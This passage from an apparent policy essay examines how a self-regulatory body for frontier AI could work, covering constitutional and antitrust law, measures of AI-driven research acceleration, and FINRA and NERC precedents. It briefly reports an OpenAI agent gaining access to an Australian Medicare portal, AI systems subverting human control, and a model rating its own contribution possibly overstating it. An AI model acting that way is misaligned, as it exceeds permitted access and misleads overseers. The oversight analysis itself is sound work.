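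Morgan's objection could still succeed in the Supreme Court. In a 2007 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the clause covers anyone with significant and continuing government authority, including people in private jobs. Duncan replied that a lower court could not adopt this view in place of *Lebron*, but that limit does not bind the Supreme Court.

If *Lebron* remains the test, frontier developers should first incorporate the body under state law, and Congress should then recognize it, as it did in horse racing. The agency could veto candidates for the board, as Thomas proposes, but it should not choose a majority of the board. Thomas also suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors. This is riskier, though a single round of appointments would not give the government the permanent appointment power it had over Amtrak.

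Congress could also avoid the objection by using a government board instead of a private one. The SEC appoints all five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, and the Supreme Court has treated that board as part of the government. An AI body built this way could still charge the industry fees, but it would lack the independence from the president that Thomas wants.

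### Conflicts of interest and fees

Under *Carter Coal*, a company may also object on due process grounds that its competitors are judging it. The horseracing Authority survived this challenge because its statute bars from its board people with a financial interest in the horses it regulates. An AI body whose members elect some of its governors would lack that defense. It could reduce the risk by letting these governors vote on general rules but keeping them out of cases against individual companies.

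How a body sets its fees can also create legal problems. The horseracing Authority based some of its fees on prize money, and the racetrack company Churchill Downs sued. According to FBT Gibbons, a federal district court in Kentucky ruled in April 2026 that the formula was arbitrary and was subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. If more courts apply that law to SROs, they could lose some of their advantage in speed. The ruling is only one unpublished decision, but an AI statute should still specify which procedures apply when the body sets its fees.

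### Why an agreement to slow down is risky

Suppose four frontier developers see AI agents cut weeks of research to days, and agree not to train a larger model for six months. Legally, this is an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce, even if they believe it is the only responsible thing to do.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but warns that courts could easily see it as an illegal restriction of output.

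The agreement may violate antitrust law even if the parties have a good motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

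A developer that slows down alone runs no such risk because it makes no agreement. In practice, though, acting alone can differ little from making an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead notes that the promise to stop competing might count as a decision by one company. Helping the other project would presumably need its consent, which could make the promise an agreement between competitors.

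### How government supervision changes antitrust law

An SRO that acts without government supervision can be liable under antitrust law, as the New York Stock Exchange was in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two securities dealers in Texas, gave the dealers no hearing and refused to explain why. The SEC had no power at the time to review that decision. The Supreme Court held that the securities laws protect an exchange from antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the securities laws work, and that nothing in them required treating the dealers this way.

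The result was different in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), which concerned fixed commission rates. Price fixing is normally the clearest kind of antitrust violation, but Congress had given the SEC power over these rates and the SEC had actively used that power. The Court therefore held that antitrust law did not apply. A pause under a rule that a federal agency had approved would be in a similar position, particularly if the statute authorized such rules. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by writing an antitrust exemption into the statute, as Thomas recommends.

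A state that wanted to create its own AI body would have to meet the standard in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people in the market it regulates has no immunity from federal antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not merely have the authority to do so. It must also have the power to veto or change those decisions, and it must not work in that market itself. Federal SROs come under different precedents, but the case is a good guide to what courts count as real supervision.

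A voluntary industry body has no such protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange safety information under a voluntary arrangement, though few details of how it works are public. No agency approves the members' agreements, so a pause arranged through the Forum would carry much the same antitrust risk as one the companies arranged directly with each other. The companies could safely join in asking the government to impose a pause, because the Supreme Court has long held that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act.

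### Whether developers need a waiver

Writers on antitrust disagreed in 2026 about how much new legal protection developers need. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones. Abbott (2026) replied in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that joint safety testing and technical standards usually help competition. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, thinks the agencies should say they will not normally challenge such work. He would not extend this assurance to naked agreements on output, which serve only to limit production, or to cases where safety is a pretext for a cartel.

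Felstead also wants new guidelines, but he prefers legislation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already treats joint research ventures more leniently. Courts judge them by the rule of reason, and companies that lose a lawsuit may owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would change it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. He also points to a 2015 law that Congress could copy for AI risks. It lets companies share information about cyberthreats without antitrust liability.

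Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a particular plan. The letter would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit but would not stop customers or rivals from suing.

Whether the companies need a waiver therefore depends on what they want to do. They can probably develop common tests for acceleration under existing law, and clear guidelines would make their lawyers more willing to approve the work. An agreement to slow down when those tests show a problem is much riskier legally, and Abbott's proposed guidelines might not cover it. To slow down together, the companies need either an exemption from Congress or an order from a government agency.

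### The Defense Production Act

Thomas suggests that developers could form an early version of the SRO before Congress passes a new statute. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among them to do so under the Defense Production Act, a law that helps the government secure industrial support for national defense. The SRO would write testing guidelines and submit them for approval to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The government could then choose to buy AI systems only from companies that followed the approved guidelines.

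Section 708 of the Act gives companies a defense against antitrust lawsuits for what they do under such an agreement. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness for it. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Federal officials monitor the companies' meetings, so such agreements have some of the supervision that the Frontier Model Forum lacks.

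An agreement on common safety tests would fit these conditions more easily than a pause. To justify a pause, the president would have to argue that the country is better defended if its leading AI companies slow down, which is hard while foreign competitors continue. An agreement would bind only the developers that chose to sign it, and the prospect of government contracts might not persuade every developer to sign.

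## Getting evidence of acceleration out of the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can show that a model can reproduce a published study, but not how much the model speeds up its developer's work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the companies' own disclosures "patchy, voluntary releases".

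### What the body would need to see

An AI body would need to know four things about each developer:

- how much of its research AI systems do, and how closely people direct them
- how much faster the company makes progress as a result
- how much computing power it gives to automated research
- what its unreleased models can do

The last item matters because developers use their best models internally before selling them. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimated growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. A regulator that tested only the models on sale would have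 underestimated the acceleration.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on the website of the research group GovAI, proposes further measures, including how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert human control, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as computers. Spending is the easiest to audit because companies already keep accounts.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

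Anthropic published an index of its own automation in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works without people). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

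Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

The index depends heavily on where raters draw the line between levels 3 and 4. Suppose an engineer writes one paragraph asking Claude to speed up a slow program, then corrects Claude twice along the way. One rater could call this close direction and another supervision. At least 64% of Anthropic's work was at level 3, so a rater who moved a quarter of that to level 4 would raise the index from 26% to 42%. The rise since February is probably too large for such disagreements to explain, but they could determine whether a rule with a threshold of, say, 40% took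 effect.

Claude is also the rater, so the index will be too high if Claude overstates its own contribution. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal limit could choose a rater or write instructions that produced lower scores.

Anthropic also reported that in the week of July 13 to 20, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. A single week may not be typical, and a regulator would need continuous records.

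Those records would have to cover all of a company's models. When OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra in August 2026, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week in the training work that OpenAI analyzed for *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers' move to other models made up for about 85% of the fall. A regulator that watched only Astra-class models would have concluded that research had slowed sharply.

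### OpenAI's automated research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a required success rate or limit how much help the system may receive, so an outsider can't check whether OpenAI has met it.

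OpenAI also reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Hours spent on a failed approach count the same as hours spent solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

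OpenAI's other data show that the agents still depend on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

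### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's safety policy treats a sustained doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it again reported that it had not reached the threshold, this time in the system card (safety test report) for Claude Opus 5.5. According to the blogger thezvi, the estimate in that card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

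METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

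METR's estimate and Anthropic's denial could both be correct, because METR compared Anthropic's pace of research with its past pace, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have had without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The true figure would be somewhat higher, because AI already gave some help in the earlier period. With the same 80% share, AI would have doubled the pace if overall progress had reached about 2.7 times the old rate, which is within METR's range.

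In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's warning threshold. A rule for an AI body would have to name the period or the imaginary company that serves as the baseline. Otherwise a developer and its regulator could accept the same data and still disagree about whether the rule applied.

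### Why the measures point in different directions

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number than either estimate. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Such answers deserve caution because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind, according to earlier METR research cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

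But even an accurate twelvefold gain could fit with a doubling of the overall pace. Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of the time a research project takes, and does that part *k* times as fast. If the steps follow one another, the whole project becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI made 55% of a project 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the project would take about half as long. The unchanged part could include waiting for a training run to finish, which takes the same time however fast the engineers write code.

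The formula also shows why the automation index is a poor measure of research speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and people did the rest as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubling is compatible with the index only if AI also speeds up the work that people still direct. Anthropic's staff told METR that this speedup was the main source of their gains. The index could therefore stay low during a dangerous acceleration, or rise sharply while some other bottleneck kept progress steady.

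### Agreeing on definitions

An AI body could start by making the companies measure the same thing. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and the people who maintain its computers. Anthropic rates tasks rather than people. Nobody can tell which company is closer to automating its work by comparing 3.1 agent-workdays at one with 26% of research at the other.

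The companies have started to look for a common measure themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could make its research agents far more useful in that stage without changing the loss.

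No single measure is enough, so the body should require several and define each in detail. For automation, it could adopt Epoch AI's list of tasks, publish worked examples that distinguish level 3 from level 4, and have its own staff rate a random sample of each company's work. Epoch AI presents its list as a first attempt, and the body would have to revise it as new kinds of work appeared. After each revision, it should keep calculating results from the old list for a while, since a change of definition could otherwise hide a change in the pace.

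### How FINRA and NERC get information

FINRA's Rule 8210 lets its staff demand documents, inspect a member firm's books and question people under oath. Anyone registered with FINRA who ignores such a demand can expect to be barred from the industry. The rule does not apply to outsiders such as a firm's customers or its bank, because FINRA has no general power to issue subpoenas.

FINRA's Rule 4530 requires firms to report certain problems without being asked. A firm generally has 30 days to report events such as a criminal charge against one of its brokers, or its own conclusion that it has committed a serious violation. It must also send FINRA statistics on customer complaints every quarter. FINRA's examiners can compare these reports with the firm's records.

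FINRA also receives data on orders and trades across the market and searches them by computer for signs of manipulation. This makes it harder for a dishonest firm to hide a trade, since the other side of the trade leaves a record too. Cloud companies could similarly report how much computing power each AI developer used and when large training runs began. They could not easily tell whether people or AI agents had designed the experiments, and their reports would miss work that some developers run in their own data centers.

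NERC relies more on lists of specific events. One reliability standard gives companies 24 hours, or until the end of the next business day, to report events such as physical attacks on equipment or the evacuation of a control center. Regional entities also audit the companies that run the grid's main control rooms about every three years. That audit cycle would be too long for AI, but the event list is worth copying. One possible entry is the running time of a company's research agents overtaking the working time of its research staff. According to OpenAI's data, this happened there in June 2026 or soon after. A company can date such an event from its records without debating what counts as leading a project.

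An AI body would need a power like FINRA's Rule 8210 to demand information from both developers and cloud suppliers. The Fifth Circuit's horseracing decision makes it risky to let a private body issue such demands alone. The supervising agency could approve in advance a list of records that developers must supply every month, and confirm any unusual demand separately.

### Stanford and Madoff

These powers did not prevent two of the largest frauds in American history. Allen Stanford's brokerage, a FINRA member, sold its customers certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua. The bank was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Bernard Madoff ran another from a New York firm that was also a FINRA member. After both schemes collapsed, FINRA's board appointed a special committee, which reported in 2009 on why FINRA's examiners had missed the frauds.

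In the Stanford case, the committee found that FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD, had received credible warnings years before the collapse. Staff were unsure whether certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities, and therefore whether they had jurisdiction, and they did not pursue the suspicion of fraud far enough. Madoff ran his fraud through his money-management business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate, but the committee found that examiners of his trading business had come across facts that deserved further questions. It recommended a dedicated fraud unit and better training, and asked for wider jurisdiction.

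Jurisdiction was an obstacle in the Madoff case, but it is a weaker excuse for Stanford, because a FINRA member was selling the certificates and FINRA could demand that firm's records. FINRA also lacked expertise, since its examiners mostly checked compliance with particular rules and were poorly prepared to recognize fraud. Its failure to follow up repeated warnings suggests it also lacked the will to press a difficult case. This weakness is not unique to SROs. The SEC's inspector general later found that SEC examiners had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997, but the SEC did not sue him until 2009.

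A developer could raise the same kind of doubt about jurisdiction by moving its automated research to a subsidiary, or by arguing that a system of many small agents isn't a frontier model. An AI statute should therefore give the body access to the records of every affiliated company. If the staff think evidence lies outside their authority, they should have to pass it to the supervising agency within a few days. They should also have to explain in writing why they closed a file on a warning, so that the agency can check whether they are ignoring a pattern.

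### Deadlines and the Medicare portal

A company can't report what it hasn't noticed. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. The case did not concern acceleration, but reports of acceleration could be delayed in the same way.

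Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out. The government found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did. Most reporting deadlines, including those in the table, shorten only the second delay.

| Rule | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 4530 | 30 days | The firm knows, or should know, of the event |
| NERC event reporting | 24 hours or the end of the next business day | The company recognizes the event |
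| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

Under a 72-hour rule, the government would have learned of the Medicare case at least a week earlier, while a 30-day rule might have changed nothing. FINRA's phrase "should know" helps with the first delay because it lets FINRA penalize a firm for failing to look. An AI body could go further and require developers to keep complete logs of what their agents do and search them at fixed intervals.

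Acceleration is usually gradual, so the body would need regular measurements as well as incident reports. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. Monthly reports would have shown that rise in steps of about four points, but it could have fallen entirely between two yearly reports.

### What state laws already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it covers models that a company uses only internally. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

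The law does not require a developer to report how much of its research AI does or how much this speeds up the work. It defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer whose agents had doubled the pace of research could conclude that no such harm was likely and not report the doubling. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but does not create a measure of acceleration either.

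OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. This requirement would add little work for OpenAI or Anthropic, since both already collect much of the data. It would matter most for developers that have published nothing.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but for an outside organization. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the automation index.

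METR's investigation, though a separate project, gives an idea of what such evaluators could learn. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They saw test scores for unreleased models, computing data, records of staffing and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. METR reported that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. That is a good argument for keeping evaluators in place permanently, since a shorter visit might have ended with METR still holding one of its earlier views.

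Anthropic set the limits of the investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

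A statute could remove this dependence. The body would choose and pay the evaluators, and a developer could not dismiss them or withdraw a topic. Their full report would go to the body's staff and the supervising agency, and only the public version would be redacted. Evaluators would still need rules on conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. An AI body could bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after inspecting it, though it would then have to pay enough to recruit people despite that restriction.

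### Keeping secrets from rivals

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious objection to any system of reporting, because a regulator that leaked research methods could itself accelerate AI development.

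The danger of competitors learning each other's confidential data is greater in an SRO because members' employees sit on its committees. Publishing only averages or totals offers little protection with only a dozen members. If three developers reported their computing power and the SRO published the total, each could subtract its own figure and make a good guess at the others'.

The body should therefore separate the people who see the evidence from the people who help write the rules. Permanent staff and embedded evaluators would examine the raw data. Committees that include employees of member companies would define the measures and would learn, at most, whether a company had crossed a threshold. This limits Thomas's idea of borrowing engineers from the members. An engineer on loan from Google could help design a test but should not read Anthropic's training records and then return to Google.

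### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Ghaffary recounts in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies in a public post of "gambling with our lives". A public resignation can draw attention to a danger, but the employee loses a job and regulators get no records to examine. A confidential channel would let a current employee tell the body which records to request.

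SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but its main protections cover only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary research engineer may be the first to notice that agents have cut a month of work to three days. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations, and acceleration is not a violation if no law requires the company to disclose it. A legal duty to report the agreed measures would solve part of this problem, because an engineer who revealed that the company had falsified them would be reporting a violation. The statute should extend protection to contractors and all research staff, and require each warning to go to the SRO and the supervising agency at the same time, so that neither could quietly drop it.

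## Writing and changing rules quickly enough

An AI body can do little with evidence of acceleration if none of its rules covers the situation. Suppose monthly reports show that AI agents at one developer have begun to plan experiments without people, while the body's rules require only safety tests before a model goes into use. The body could act under its existing rules, but it would need a new one to require that people approve each experiment. A rule that took two years to write would come too late for a change as fast as the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research in 2026.

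### How FINRA changes a rule

FINRA's staff draft a rule and its board approves it. For a major change, FINRA often asks for public comment before it goes to the SEC, and no law limits how long this stage takes. Once FINRA files the proposal, section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act sets deadlines for the SEC:

1. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments.
2. Within 45 days of publication, which it can extend to 90, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens proceedings on whether to reject it.
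3. If it opens proceedings, it has 180 days from publication to decide, or 240 with an extension.
4. If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

Some rule changes take effect on the day FINRA files them, including new fees and changes to its internal administration. Changes that do not significantly affect investors or competition also take effect that day, although FINRA usually has to wait 30 days before applying them. The SEC can suspend any of these changes within 60 days and then put it through the ordinary procedure.

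This shortcut would suit an AI body's reporting forms. The body could add a question about how long research agents run without human help and start collecting answers a month later, unless the agency objected.

The automatic approval in step 4 is riskier to copy. It stops an agency from blocking a rule by ignoring it, but it would also let a weak rule take effect because the agency was too busy to review it. A developer could then argue in court that a private body had made the rule alone. A safer statute would set the same deadlines and let the SRO ask a court to order a decision if the agency missed them.

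The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, but this power is more a check on an SRO than a way to act quickly. The SEC has to publish the amendment and take comments, much as it would for a rule of its own. In 1988 it used the power to bar stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of existing shareholders. The SEC took about a year to adopt that amendment, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because it went beyond the purposes of the statute.

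### How NERC writes a standard

A NERC standard starts with a formal request, which anyone can submit. If NERC's Standards Committee accepts it, a drafting team of mostly industry experts writes the text. NERC publishes the draft for comment, and a pool of registered voters then votes on it. The voters belong to segments such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. A company and its affiliates share one vote in each segment they belong to.

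The draft needs two thirds of the weighted vote. Each segment has a weight *w* of 1 if at least ten of its members vote, or one tenth per voter if fewer do. The result is

approval = sum of (*w* × share of the segment voting yes) / sum of *w*

Suppose 100 generators and 100 transmission owners vote, and 40% of each group votes yes. Ten government bodies and ten small customers also vote, all yes. Only 100 of the 220 voters (45%) support the draft, but the weighted approval is (0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 70%, so the draft passes. The weights stop the largest groups from winning just because they have more voters.

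An AI body could not copy this formula unchanged. A segment of twelve developers would have full weight, while a segment of three cloud companies would have a weight of only 0.3. The statute would have to set the weights and decide whether outside researchers and the public get their own segments.

If the draft fails a ballot, the team revises it and NERC holds another. After a successful final ballot, NERC's trustees adopt the standard and file it with FERC, which has no statutory deadline for its decision. FERC can approve the standard or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. FERC's regulations let it set a deadline when it orders NERC to write a standard.

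In practice FERC rarely sends a standard back. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), by two FERC lawyers writing in their own names, recounts that FERC usually approves a standard and orders NERC to improve it, so that an imperfect rule applies while NERC works on a better one. When FERC approved the first 83 standards in 2007, it ordered changes to 56 of them and issued more than 330 detailed instructions.

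NERC was slow to carry out these orders. It had told FERC in 2007 that it could develop most standards within 12 months and more complicated ones within 15. By 2010 a standard took 21.7 months on average, and NERC had dealt with only about 15% of the 2007 instructions. FERC was partly responsible for the backlog, since it had given the same pool of industry experts hundreds of changes to make at once.

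FERC also worried that voters could block a standard it had ordered. It cited one project voters had delayed indefinitely by rejecting drafts, and in March 2010 it told NERC to change its procedures. Since 2011, NERC's trustees have been able to hold a public conference and then a ballot with a 60% threshold, or to have a committee or NERC's managers draft a standard that meets FERC's order. In 2023 they gained a similar power for extraordinary circumstances in which FERC has not ordered a standard.

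The trustees did not use their 2011 power to bypass the voters until 2024. FERC had ordered standards for solar plants, wind farms and batteries, and one draft failed several ballots because voters disagreed about exemptions for older equipment. With FERC's deadline approaching, NERC held a conference, the team revised the draft, and it passed. The trustees' power probably helped, because opponents could no longer keep the old rules by voting no indefinitely.

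Companies also vote against drafts because they fear penalties for mistakes under an unfamiliar standard. First and Faugust report that NERC plans to relax enforcement for a period after some new standards take effect, hoping to reach agreement faster. For a rule about acceleration, a long grace period could use up the time saved by the faster vote.

### Four rules and how long they took

The table follows four rules from the incident that exposed the problem to the supervising agency's approval.

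| Rule | Incident | Agency's order | SRO's filing | Approval | Incident to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in trading of single stocks | May 6, 2010 | None | May 2010 | June 10, 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Physical security of the grid | April 16, 2013 | March 7, 2014 | May 23, 2014 | November 20, 2014 | 19 months |
| First winter-preparedness standards | February 2011 | None | June 17, 2021 | August 2021 | 10½ years |
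| First standards for computing loads | July 2024 | July 16, 2026 | November 2026 | Pending in December 2026 | 29 months so far |

**Trading pauses.** On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent. Four days later, the chairman of the SEC met the heads of the exchanges and FINRA. Within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges and FINRA filed matching rules to stop trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% in five minutes. The SEC approved the rules on June 10 as a six-month trial.

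The quick rule was crude. Its first pause came six days later, when mistaken trades briefly doubled the price of the Washington Post Company's shares. The exchanges and FINRA designed a better system that blocks trades too far from a stock's recent price. The SEC approved it in May 2012 and it began operating in April 2013, almost three years after the crash. Until then, the first rule partly protected investors.

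The exchanges and FINRA had agreed on a trading pause in two weeks, but they needed years to agree on another reform from the same month, an expensive database of all stock orders and trades for collecting evidence. The SEC proposed the database in May 2010, and in 2012 it gave the exchanges and FINRA 270 days to write a joint plan. It then extended the deadline more than once, and approved a plan only in November 2016.

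**Physical security.** In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. Almost eleven months later, FERC ordered NERC to produce a security standard within 90 days, and NERC did so in 77. The standard required owners to identify the few substations whose loss could destabilize the grid, assess the threats to them and write a security plan.

FERC gave its approval 583 days after the attack. It took 325 days to give the order and 181 to approve the result, while NERC's work in between took 77 days, or 13% of the total. An AI statute that speeds up only the private body would leave most of a delay like this in place.

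The first version of the standard needed further revision, and NERC (2026) put a fourth version before its trustees in mid-2026.

**Winter preparedness.** In February 2011, a freeze shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest and caused blackouts. NERC began work on a standard but dropped it after one of its committees in 2013 ranked extreme weather as a low priority. It relied on voluntary guidelines and training instead. First and Faugust call this "perhaps one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's history. NERC returned to mandatory standards only after another cold spell in 2018.

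Those standards were still unfinished in February 2021, when a freeze in Texas led to the largest deliberate power cuts in US history and hundreds of deaths. An earlier standard might have kept more plants running, but it could not have prevented every failure, because the natural gas supply, which NERC does not regulate, also failed. FERC later cited a 2019 survey in which a third of power plant owners and operators still had no winter provisions.

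NERC filed its first winter standards four months after the Texas disaster. They became enforceable in April 2023, twelve years after the first freeze. A second set, which FERC approved in 2023, gave owners five years to protect existing plants and set no deadline for some repairs. FERC ordered NERC to fix both problems and, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*, approved two further standards in February 2024. NERC's trustees used their special powers again in January 2025 to finish the current version of the main standard, and FERC approved it that September.

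**Computing loads.** In July 2024 a group of data centers suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid. When this happens, operators have to cut generation quickly, or the imbalance can damage equipment and spread. NERC formed a task force that October and issued an alert in September 2025 (Lauby 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). It did not authorize work on a mandatory standard until March 18, 2026, twenty months after the incident.

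FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued on July 16, gave NERC until December 31 to file the first standards. NERC was already working on them and had told FERC in March that it would meet this date. The drafting team expected to have a nearly final text on July 16, according to a schedule in a presentation that PJM (2026), a regional grid operator, posted before the order. FERC explained that it issued the order because it wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

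The remaining steps went quickly. NERC gave the public 30 days to comment and scheduled the first ballot for the last ten of them (*Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads*, 2026). The standards passed the final ballot by October 15 (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). The process took about eight months from authorization to filing, well under half of the 2010 average. In early December the standards were not yet binding because they still needed FERC's approval.

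The proposed coverage shrank. In April NERC proposed to register computing sites that use at least 20 megawatts and connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). By October the standards would cover only sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). There may be good engineering reasons for the higher thresholds, but they also leave fewer companies with a reason to fight the rule. In 2006 FERC warned NERC not to file compromises based on the "lowest common denominator", an obvious danger when a standard needs both a quick vote and a large majority.

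### How long government agencies take

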